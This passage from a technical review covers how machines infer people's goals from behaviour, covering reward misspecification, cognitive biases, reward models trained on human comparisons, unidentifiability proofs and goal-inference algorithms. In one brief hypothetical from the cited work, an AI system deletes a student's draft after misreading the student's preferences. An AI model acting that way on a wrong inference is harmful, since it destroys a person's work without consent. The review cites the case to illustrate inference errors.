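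Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' squared error because it treats a reward and the same reward multiplied by ten as far apart, although they lead to the same decisions, and treats two faint but opposite preferences as close. They add that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, which breaks one of the conditions for the encouraging result. The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's cover every reward a person could have, while Hong and colleagues' cover situations in which the data identify the reward well.

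### Inconsistent and ignorant actors

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that people discount at a constant rate, but people with present bias do not. In the earlier example, someone who values fruit at 14 units and chocolate at 10 picks fruit only 24 per cent of the time when choosing for today, but 70 per cent when choosing for next week.

Suppose an observer knows the value of the chocolate and the daily discount, but wrongly assumes that the person has no present bias (β = 1). From the choices for today, the observer infers that the fruit is worth 9.8 units, and would stock the kitchen with chocolate. From the choices for next week, the observer infers that the fruit is worth 13.1 units, and would stock the kitchen with fruit. An observer who saw both sets of choices would at least notice that something was wrong.

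Ignorance can cause an even larger error. Suppose a loaf from the bakery is worth 4 units to a shopper and a bun from the market is worth 1, but the shopper is 90 per cent sure that the bakery is closed. Going to the bakery seems worth 0.4 units, so with β = 1 the shopper goes to the market 65 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks the shopper knows the bakery is open infers from these choices that a bun is worth 0.6 units more than a loaf, when it is actually worth 3 units less.

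*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) handles both problems by including them in the observer's model of the person. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the method uses an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. The observer can then recognize that someone who gives in to chocolate today may still want fruit. But the observer must also infer the person's beliefs and discounting along with their preferences, which takes more evidence.

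### Options the person never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that treats the shopper as having compared the two will infer that they like flashy wrapping and paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce errors about which options a person was choosing from.

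Simulated people demonstrated the best path they could think of across a grid with patches of lava. A robot inferred their rewards, sometimes with the wrong list of possible paths, and then planned its own path. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average because its list was wrong. A negative number means the robot did better with the wrong list than with the right one.

| Error in the robot's list | Who has the best path | Average loss |
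|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's paths | Both | 0.04 |
| Includes paths the person didn't have | Both | −0.04 |
| Both errors | Both | −0.001 |
| Includes paths the person didn't have | Only the robot | 0.23 |
| Both errors | Only the robot | 2.06 |

The last case is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst path on the robot's list. In one run, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long path with as much lava as possible.

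Each row covers only 24 simulations, and the median loss was zero in every row. A few large losses, the worst of them 24.7, account for the high average in the last row. Still, a plausible human bias was enough to cause a loss of 0.67. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so they had to cross lava, and the robot assumed that the person had rejected a path that avoided it.

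Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot's list of options may be safer too long than too short, since extra options did little harm when the person had the best path available. But an extra option misleads the robot in the peanut example. Under the Boltzmann formula, a longer list also brings in more near-duplicates, which distort the probabilities.

### Reward models trained on human comparisons

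Developers usually assume a single β when they train reward models. This does no harm, even if the value is wrong, as long as the true β is the same for every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows what can happen when β varies because raters notice some differences more easily than others.

Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people spot. The Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of the Boltzmann formula, treats both as a small difference in reward. Xing replaces it with

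log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × (difference in reward)

where β now depends on how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a bias such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and η is zero. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but hardly notice what makes A better than either of them:

| Comparison | True difference | β | Raters who choose the better answer |
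|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority picks the better option in every comparison, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives A a score of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. It ranks B first because B's clear win over C outweighs A's narrow majority over B. Collecting more votes from the same raters would not change the ranking.

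If the developer knew each β, they could recover the true differences by dividing the log-odds by β, but they would still need far more votes when attention was low. Identifying the better of two answers that differ by one unit, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, takes at least 4 votes at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1.

Xing looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, then for any three models the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds (weighted by number of votes) could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from chance. The excess is statistically reliable but small. Xing notes that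 it may not come from limited attention, because pooling different people and questions can produce the same pattern.

Varying β can also be part of the remedy. Horter and colleagues lower β when a language model classifies a rater's choice as probably reflecting a cognitive bias. They tested this method on questions designed to provoke such biases, using simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They then used the resulting reward model to train a small language model. Before training, the small model answered 42.4 per cent of the questions in the larger of two datasets correctly. Training reduced this to 1.8 per cent when β was fixed at 1, but raised it to 67.6 per cent when β varied.

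A minority of correct labels can outweigh a biased majority because β determines how much each label affects the scores. If the correct label has a β of 0.9 and the three biased ones have 0.1 each, the correct answer scores higher, since 0.9 is more than 3 × 0.1. If the judge is less sure and the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the biased answer scores higher. The results likewise depended on how often the judge detected each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases it detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time.

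These questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct, so a biased choice was clearly a mistake. But when someone prefers a shorter answer or a warmer tone, a judge may mistake that real preference for a bias, just as the active inference observer mistook a liking for trees for curiosity. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and defend reinterpreting people's choices only where psychologists have long-standing evidence that people choose less rationally.

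## Can goals be separated from beliefs, biases and limits?

If a rater tends to choose shorter answers, calling this a bias or a real preference can explain every choice equally well. An observer sees only a person's actions, and has to infer both what the person wants and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns wants into actions the planner. It maps a reward function to behaviour, so it contains all the person's biases and limits.

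Suppose a walker always goes to the bakery and never to the market. All the explanations in the table fit this behaviour equally well, although the one in the first row is the most obvious.

| What the walker wants | How the walker plans |
|---|---|
| Bread | Picks the best option |
| To avoid bread | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to the bakery regardless |
| To take each step of this route for its own sake | Picks the most rewarding next step |

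Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

An observer who knows nothing about how people plan cannot rule out making a serious mistake when acting on a person's behalf. Whatever the observer does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

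### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and argue that this measure favours the wrong explanations.

Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Saying that a walker wants nothing in particular adds only a few lines to that program, and so does saying that the walker wants each step for its own sake. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be. Two minus signs are also enough to turn a walker who wants bread and plans well into one who wants to avoid bread and plans badly, with the same behaviour.

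The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how much of each price came from the number and how much from the person's tastes.

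The first part of this argument is a proof that holds for any reasonable programming language. The second is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the conjecture. Even if the true explanation were as short as any other, its reversal would be about equally short, so simplicity would be no basis for choosing between them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

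In practice nobody thinks the walker is trying to avoid bread. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. Resource rationality might supply some of these assumptions by treating apparent mistakes as good uses of limited thought in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this, partly because it would require humans to aim for evolutionary fitness.

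Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help separate their goals from their beliefs. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. An observer who could see whether she calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner would know which explanation was right. With a human brain, though, the observer would first have to work out what each step of the reasoning meant.

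An easier way to identify Alice's goal would be to watch her play when she already knows Bob's cards. This works only if she has the same goal in both games and acts sensibly on what she knows. Those are also normative assumptions, but they are modest, and most practical methods rely on something similar.

### What each model leaves undetermined

The three models of behaviour are themselves strong normative assumptions. For example, the Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities for a single choice if β and all the values change sign, so requiring β to be positive rules out the walker who wants to avoid bread but plans badly.

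The scale of the rewards is unknown. This doesn't affect the order of one person's preferences, but it matters when a machine has to compare people. Suppose two shoppers want the last loaf. Given a choice between a loaf and a bun, the first takes the loaf 95 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent. If β is 1 for both, the loaf is worth about three units more than the bun to the first shopper and one unit more to the second, so the first should have it. But if the first shopper is instead more consistent, with a β of 3, the loaf is worth about one unit more than the bun to each of them.

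In the resource-rational model, people weigh the effort of thinking against how much they care about the result. In the smaller version of the route game, a player who had found +5 on one route could gain another 1.25 points on average by checking the other. If each point is worth v to the player and checking takes effort c, they should check when 1.25v exceeds c. A player who stops may find planning tiresome or may not care much about points, and an observer can infer only the ratio of c to v from their choices.

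In active inference, the strength of preferences trades off against precision. Suppose one option wins 60 per cent of the time and another wins 50 per cent but provides 0.1 nats more information. In the formula that Gijsen and colleagues used for the two-step task, where a win is worth 2λ nats more than a loss, three quite different people would choose as follows:

| Sharpness of preferences (λ) | Precision (γ) | Chance of choosing the option that wins more |
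|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 72% |

A few dozen choices would usually be enough to tell the first person from the other two, but telling the second from the third would take thousands. The same difficulty affects the study's λ estimates, which cluster below 1 and near 10. We can tell from an estimate near 10 that information hardly influenced the person, but not how strong their preferences were, so the two sharp peaks may exaggerate how much people differ.

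Beliefs can also produce behaviour that looks like curiosity. The same study allowed for people starting with different expectations of how often options pay out. Someone who expects untried options to pay out often will try them even if they place no value on information.

### Can a machine learn people's biases from data?

A student expects to finish a paper in two weeks, starts a month early, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly attributes this to heavy discounting of later rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine an AI system that acts on this conclusion by deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

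They tried to avoid such errors by learning the planner from behaviour instead of assuming a particular bias. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always picks the worst option is consistent too. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

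If the person's goals are known in some tasks, a neural network first learns to predict behaviour from the rewards in those tasks. The observer then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces what the person did in the other tasks. If no goals are known, the method learns the network and the rewards together, while pushing the network towards optimal behaviour.

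The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others gave in to nearby temptations. Learning how the demonstrators planned could give more accurate estimates of their rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network used to learn this only approximated planning, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about the demonstrator inferred rewards more accurately.

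Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as networks became better at planning, so the loss may be temporary. Even with a better network, the method would still need one of the extra assumptions, because otherwise opposite goals would fit the data equally well.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

A forager that soon returns to an empty food box may believe that food reappears quickly, or may not mind the effort of checking. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, infer the forager's beliefs and rewards together. They assume that the forager acts almost optimally given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

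The method starts with a guess about how the forager thinks the world works and what it finds rewarding. It uses this guess to estimate what the forager believed at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the observed actions more probable, and repeats these two steps until the guess stops improving.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated forager with two boxes whose colours gave unreliable clues about whether they held food. At one box, food appeared with a probability of 15 per cent at each step, but the forager thought it was 20 per cent. The forager also had its own penalties for travelling and opening a box. The method recovered both the mistaken beliefs and the penalties.

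This is possible partly because a change of colour affects what the forager believes but not the effort of opening the box, so the forager's reactions give evidence about its beliefs in particular. The inference was also easier because the observer knew the structure of the task, saw everything the forager saw, and correctly assumed how the forager planned. A person who is misinformed and also plans in a biased way would be harder to interpret.

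### Measuring one person's planning costs

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, tested a similar idea on people. They played a version of the route game, in which players click to uncover rewards before choosing a path. Points earned money, so the players' goal was known, and the method estimated how burdensome each player found different kinds of planning.

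In simulations, the method recovered the costs fairly well. The correlation between true and estimated costs ranged from 0.54 for the effort of each click to 0.88 for the best-recovered cost. Felso also tested whether the method could detect who had been given a high cost for looking ahead, by making 335 people wait after each click. In one condition, players waited 7 seconds after looking one step ahead, 12 seconds after two steps and 17 seconds after three.

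It was 70 per cent accurate at classifying whether people had a high or low imposed cost for looking ahead, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Felso's summary overstates this result by describing the cost as reliably recovered for around 70 per cent of people. Accuracy was 51 per cent for the added cost of each click, although that cost had also failed to change the number of clicks as expected.

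Estimating the size of the cost was harder still. The imposed cost of looking ahead was 0, 2, 5 or 10, and predictions for new people had a typical error of 3.97. If the four levels were equally common, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 3.8. The method can therefore help sort people into rough groups, but it can't yet measure an individual's cost.

Different explanations also fitted the same clicks. Felso simulated data from the three leading versions of the model, each with different costs. When the fullest version fitted best, the data were almost equally likely to have come from any of the three. Adding a discount rate and a dislike of risk improved the fit to people's clicks as measured by BIC, but the larger model did not match how participants behaved. So even when the goal is known, short-sighted clicking could reflect the effort of looking ahead or people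 valuing later rewards less.

### Biases in what people notice

Mistakes can also come from leaving something out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build on value-guided construal, the theory that people plan with a simplified picture of the scene. They add a bias towards or away from certain kinds of object:

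P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the picture + bias)

The observer knows the rewards and looks for the biases that make the person's actions most probable, summing that probability over all the mental pictures the person might have had. In one example, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch and avoids the second. With a stronger bias, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

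Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different combination of biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made five trips through each of 25 scenes. The method recovered biases about cones well but biases about parked cars much less well, because the value of noticing a parked car outweighs most biases.

Suppose that noticing a cone saves a driver 10 points and noticing a parked car saves 100. According to the formula, if the bias against cones strengthens from −5 to −10, the chance of noticing the cone falls from 98 to 27 per cent. With the same change in the bias against parked cars, the driver still notices the car almost every time, so the observer can't measure that bias until it is strong enough to change what the driver does.

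The researchers also applied the method to recorded traffic scenes, which shows that it can handle more realistic roads. The drivers in those scenes were still simulated, so its ability to identify what real drivers overlook remains untested.

### Choosing more informative situations

If some situations reveal more about a person's limits than others, researchers can choose which ones to use. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) score each environment by how much it should reduce an observer's uncertainty about those limits. To calculate the score, they simulate planners with different limits, infer the limits from the planners' behaviour, and average the information gained.

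They used the route game again, with branching paths of different lengths and simulated planners that looked one, two or three steps ahead. In the shortest version, all three planners behaved alike, so the observer identified the right one a third of the time, which is chance. With five levels of branches, the observer identified all three correctly in a first test. That test seems to have been very small, since every score was a multiple of one third. In a larger set of simulations, accuracy was 69 per cent with five levels and 72 per cent with six.

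Even the six-level game provided only 0.52 nats of information on average, less than half the 1.10 nats needed to remove all uncertainty about three equally likely planners. The best environment also depends on the purpose. Longer paths usually gave more information in total, but shorter ones often gave more per click, which matters when participants have limited time.

A better environment can help distinguish only between explanations the observer has considered. In this experiment, the observer knew the rewards and the form of the planner, so the experiment shows how to measure a limit within a model, but not how to test whether the model is right.

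### What can an observer learn from someone who is still learning?

A newcomer to a town tries the bakery, the market and a café before settling on a favourite. The early visits reflect ignorance as well as preference, so an observer who treats early and later visits alike may infer the wrong goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer about the goals of two kinds of learner.

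The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as this learner by copying its latest choice, but may learn nothing about the other options. A newcomer who always goes to the bakery might find the café nearly as good or might hate it. Both explanations fit every visit, so the observer would not know where to send the newcomer if the bakery closed.

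The second learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of reward that become accurate over time. This learner goes on making mistakes, and how often it makes each one shows how much worse that option is. The observer counts the choices so far and calculates

estimated reward of an option = (1/β) × (log of its frequency − average log frequency) + constant

If the newcomer has made 60 visits to the bakery, 30 to the market and 10 to the café, and β = 1, the observer estimates that the bakery is worth ln 2 = 0.69 more than the market, and the market ln 3 = 1.10 more than the café. These estimates include early visits made before the newcomer knew the options, but those visits matter less as the total grows. If the newcomer learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weaker for options the newcomer rarely chooses.

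To use this formula, the observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards in advance, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards, scaled by β. Real people may not fit either description of a learner. The second learner must eventually estimate every option's value perfectly, which a person with limited time to think could not do. It is also an open conjecture that some method can predict the Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a similarly small error.

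### Learning prior preferences from demonstrations

Active inference researchers usually choose an agent's preferences by hand, often by making the final goal the preferred outcome at every moment. Shin and colleagues instead learn the preferences from an expert's demonstrations. The learned preferences depend on the current observation, so the agent can prefer one thing at the start of a task and another near the end. A second agent's reward then combines these preferences with a bonus for gaining information. In their experiments, this worked about as well as standard inverse reinforcement learning methods.

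Good performance shows that the learned preferences are useful for the task, but the expert may not share them. Like shaped preferences, the learned preferences can include part of the expert's route, such as a habitual detour. In that case, the machine has learned something close to the last explanation in the first table, where the walker wants each step for its own sake.

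## Can these models infer goals fast enough in complex environments?

To infer someone's goal, an observer has to plan what that person would do for each goal and each set of beliefs they might have. Someone watching a walker therefore has more planning to do than the walker, who plans for only one errand.

If the walker can take any of five actions at each of ten steps, 5^10 = 9,765,625 action sequences are possible. Scoring all of them for five possible goals takes about 49 million calculations, and allowing for three possible beliefs about which shops are open raises the total to about 146 million.

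Dynamic programming avoids listing every sequence by starting at the last step and working backwards, storing the value of the best continuation from each place. On a map with 100 street corners, this takes 100 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 calculations for each goal. The observer can then interpret each new step by looking up the stored values. Trying a different β doesn't require recalculating them, because the usual version of the Boltzmann formula uses β only to turn those values into probabilities. However, the observer has to plan again to try a different belief or a different limit on planning.

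Dynamic programming saves much less when the walker can't see everything. Suppose that for each of ten shops, the walker may know it is open, know it is closed, or not know. That makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible states of knowledge. The walker could be in any of them at any of the 100 corners, so the observer has to calculate values for 5.9 million situations instead of 100.

### When is goal inference provably hard?

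Finding the best explanation for someone's actions can be hard even when the planning is done. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues take the probability of each action under each goal as given and ask how the remaining computation grows with the size of the problem.

They prove that the models Baker and colleagues used for the moving dots are tractable, including the version in which the goal can change at every step. This means that the amount of computation stays manageable as the problem gets larger. With five goals and ten steps, there are again 9,765,625 possible sequences of goals, but the observer can go through the steps in order, keeping only the most probable sequence that ends in each goal. Each step after the first then takes 25 comparisons, for a total of 225.

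Inferring goals becomes NP-hard when a person pursues several at once, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time. For example, a shopper who may or may not want each of 30 items has 2^30 possible shopping lists, more than a billion. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a goal inference problem. Each condition in the puzzle, such as "goal 1 or not goal 2", becomes an action that the person takes only if their goals meet that condition. A method that could always infer goals from actions could therefore solve every such puzzle.

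Blokpoel and colleagues also show that the problem stays hard when each goal has only two possible values, and argue that it stays hard when the observer sees a single action. The single-action argument only works if a compact rule gives the action's probability. A table listing the probability for every combination of values for 30 two-valued goals would have more than a billion rows.

The problem is easy in two special cases. In the first, people pursue only a few goals at a time and each goal has few possible values. Three goals with five values each have only 125 combinations. In the second, one explanation is much more probable than the rest, so the observer can abandon most alternatives early. However, the observer may not know in advance that such an explanation exists.

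These results concern the worst case, and people usually understand each other quickly. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) considers the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's proposal that culture makes people easier to interpret, through imitation, teaching and social norms, and compares it with the results in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014). Habits that keep people to a few goals at a time could help create the first easy case, and conventions that give an action one obvious meaning could create the second. Sharing the same goals isn't enough, since the shared set may still be huge.

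Zeppi and Blokpoel assume that culture has these effects but do not measure them. They also warn that settling for an approximate answer does not automatically make a hard problem easy. They illustrate the stakes with a computer that carries out 100,000 operations a second. For an input of size n = 50, a method that needs n² operations takes 25 milliseconds, while one that needs 2^n takes about 357 years.

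### Which kind of inference is planning?

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers have used the name "planning as inference" for several different calculations, which can recommend different actions.

The earlier choice between walking and taking the tram to the bakery shows the difference. Walking succeeds on 60 per cent of days, and the tram always succeeds if the person waits to see where it stops before deciding which way to turn. The table gives each option's score as a percentage.

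| Kind of inference | What it scores | Tram | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable successful future | 50 | 60 |
| Marginal | All successful futures, if later actions are random | 50 | 60 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | 50 | 60 |
| Planning | The best policy, which can react to where the tram stops | 100 | 60 |

Only the last row recommends the tram.

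Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write all four as one optimisation problem. Each finds the distribution over futures that maximises the same combination of probability and reward, plus an entropy term. The entropy term is the only thing that differs. For planning it is

H(first state) + Σ H(next state | state, action)

and marginal inference adds Σ H(action | state). The extra term gives credit for uncertainty about the person's own actions, as though they were a matter of chance. MAP inference has no entropy term at all.

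MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same answer in deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, marginal MAP comes closest to planning but is harder to compute. It is NP-hard even for an ordinary Markov decision process, where planning takes only one backward and one forward pass.

The same formulation suggests a method, value belief propagation, for planning when there are too many states to list. Each part of the problem repeatedly passes messages to the parts it affects until the messages stop changing. For example, a building with 20 doors, each open or closed, has more than a million states. If there are five actions and each door's next state depends on three doors, the method needs a table of 20 × 5 × 2^4 = 1,600 entries for each time step. The messages may never stop changing, and even if they do, the answer is approximate.

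Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 small artificial problems. It beat exact versions of the other kinds of inference when outcomes were highly random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when outcomes were nearly certain. On 60 tasks from a planning competition, it was competitive in all six domains and clearly beat a strong marginal MAP planner in the two most random ones.

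To keep the updates well behaved, the method mixes in a little marginal inference. The paper proves that this is equivalent to maximum-entropy planning, the version of the Boltzmann model with a bonus for having choices later. An observer could therefore use value belief propagation to calculate Boltzmann likelihoods in large environments, although the paper tests only planning, not goal inference.

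### Planning with expected free energy

Active inference adds the value of information, which depends on what the person believes when the information arrives. Sophisticated inference accounts for this by searching a tree of possible actions and observations. With five actions and two possible observations at each step, a full tree has ten branches per step and 10 billion paths after ten steps. *Branching Time Active Inference* and later work reduce the computation this search requires.

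In a 2025 draft of the work on epistemic priors, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues describe another option, dynamic programming, which calculates expected free energy recursively instead of searching a tree. But Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, point out that dynamic programming over states does not apply to the information term. For example, the noticeboard is worth reading only once, but a planner that stores one value for each place cannot represent the change in value after the first reading.

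Message passing is the newest approach. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, extend the analysis of planning as inference to expected free energy. They start from the variational free energy F of a model that includes the person's preferences, and minimise

F + Σ H(a_t | s_{t−1}) + Σ [2H(o_t | s_t, θ) − H(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t) − H(o_t | s_t)]

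where a, s and o are actions, states and observations, and θ stands for fixed facts the person doesn't know, such as where the traps are. The first sum is the planning correction, which removes the credit for random actions. The second adds the terms specific to expected free energy. It penalises ambiguous observations, favours keeping future states varied, and rewards observations that give information about θ.

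These terms depend on the same beliefs the planner is computing. Nuijten and colleagues therefore treat the conditional probabilities in the terms as extra unknowns, and alternate between updating those and updating the beliefs. The updates may not settle, because the terms push them in opposite directions. They usually did settle within 150 rounds, after the researchers had chosen a setting for each environment that slows the changes.

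They ran the planner 1,000 times on each of three small grids. On a frozen lake, where the agent can switch on a scanner to find the holes, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a simpler planner without the information terms. In RockSample, a four-by-four grid with three rocks, it collected 99 per cent of the valuable rocks and the simpler planner collected none. In Wumpus World, where the agent must find gold and hazards from faint clues, it succeeded 41 per cent of the time and the simpler planner 6 per cent.

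The RockSample result overstates how essential the information terms are. Picking up an unchecked rock loses points on average, so the planner without those terms went straight to the exit. It assigned no value to checking because its beliefs about the rocks stayed fixed while it planned. As in the example of the noticeboard on the way to the market, a planner that accounted for how a check could change its later actions would value checking even without the information terms.

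The largest of these planning tasks comes from Nuijten and colleagues' earlier work on epistemic priors. In DoorKey, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid sees only the three-by-three area around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Standard active inference software cannot run the task because it has to list every state and observation. The new planner stores a separate set of probabilities for each time step instead of one for every possible future, so its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the plan. It solved 89 of 100 puzzles. It also solved 89 when the epistemic priors were removed and the planning correction was kept, so its success came from efficient planning rather than from valuing information.

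The planner was also slow by an observer's standards. It adjusted its plan 3,000 times before every move, and an average run took about 31 moves. An observer who used it to compare five possible goals would need roughly 465,000 adjustments to interpret one run.

### Planning in a learned world

In all these tasks, the researchers gave the agent most of its model of the world. In November 2026, Nuijten and de Vries presented an agent that instead learns a neural network model of its surroundings from scratch and plans by using the model to simulate what would happen. It tracks uncertainty only about the network's last layer, which makes expected information gain easy to calculate.

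The experiments used four standard control problems in which the agent has to swing or drive something into position. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so the agent couldn't use it to find the goal from farther away. The table shows the percentage of time each agent kept the system in the goal region on its tenth attempt, averaged over ten runs. The strongest competitor was PETS, a planner from reinforcement learning. Here it had an exploration bonus, whose size the researchers tuned for each problem.

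| Problem | Active inference | Without information terms | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 33 | 32 |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 21 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 5 |

Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random on three problems. When the goal was too far away to appear in its simulations, every plan looked equally good, so it stayed near its starting point. This shows that the agent needed some reason to explore, but not that the reason has to be expected free energy. On the cart-pole, where random movement soon reveals the goal, the information terms made no difference.

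The balance between pursuing goals and gathering information still depends on how sharp the researchers make the agent's preferences. One value worked for all four problems, an advantage over a bonus that needs tuning for each. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right value to change on larger problems, and call their results a proof of concept. The agent also retrains its whole model every 100 steps. Neither it nor any competitor could manage a cart-pole with walls close to the cart.

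The main limitation for goal inference is that the researchers told the agent which observations to prefer. An observer has to infer preferences from behaviour, and would also need to know what model of the world the person had learned by each point in time. None of these active inference planners has been used to infer anyone's goals.

### Following a plan as it unfolds

An observer needs to work out only enough of a person's plan to explain what the person has done so far, not a complete plan for every situation they might face. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on this in Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which infers goals by modelling people as planning a little, acting and then planning again.

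The method represents the observer's uncertainty with a set of guesses, called particles. Each particle contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each new observation, the method does the following:

1. It checks whether a few particles hold most of the weight. If so, it resamples, copying particles in proportion to their weights and dropping most of the unlikely ones.
2. It may then rejuvenate the particles by proposing changes to them.
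3. It moves each particle forward one step. If the particle's plan already covers the situation, this takes no new planning. If the plan has run out, the method runs the limited planner to extend it.
4. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what the observer saw.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that contain it, as a share of the weight of all particles.

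Suppose an observer of the walker starts with four equally weighted particles. In one, the walker is going to the market past the noticeboard. In another, the walker is going to the market by the plain route, and in the other two, to the bakery by the plain route. The observer sees the walker on the noticeboard route, but allows a 10 per cent chance of having misread the scene. The observer therefore multiplies the first particle's weight by 0.9 and the others' by 0.1, which gives the first 75 per cent of the total and the others about 8 per cent each. The probability that the walker is going to the market is now about 83 per cent.

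Resampling concentrates computation on the best guess, but it can drop the true goal. If the bakery has a probability of 17 per cent and the method draws four new particles independently, there is a 48 per cent chance that none of them has the bakery as its goal. Using more particles makes this less likely, and rejuvenation can restore a lost goal. One kind of rejuvenation proposes a new goal, favouring goals that look close to the person's present position. The other finds roughly where a particle's predicted path departed from the real one and replans from there. A standard acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) decides whether to keep each change, so that the proposals don't bias the result.

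Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a Boltzmann policy for every goal in advance. They also tested an "oracle" version, which is given the actor's path beforehand and concentrates its calculations there. The oracle can't be used to infer goals live, but it shows how well the Boltzmann model performs when it is less limited by computing power. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when three-quarters of the path was visible, and its average time per step.

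| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Lettered blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
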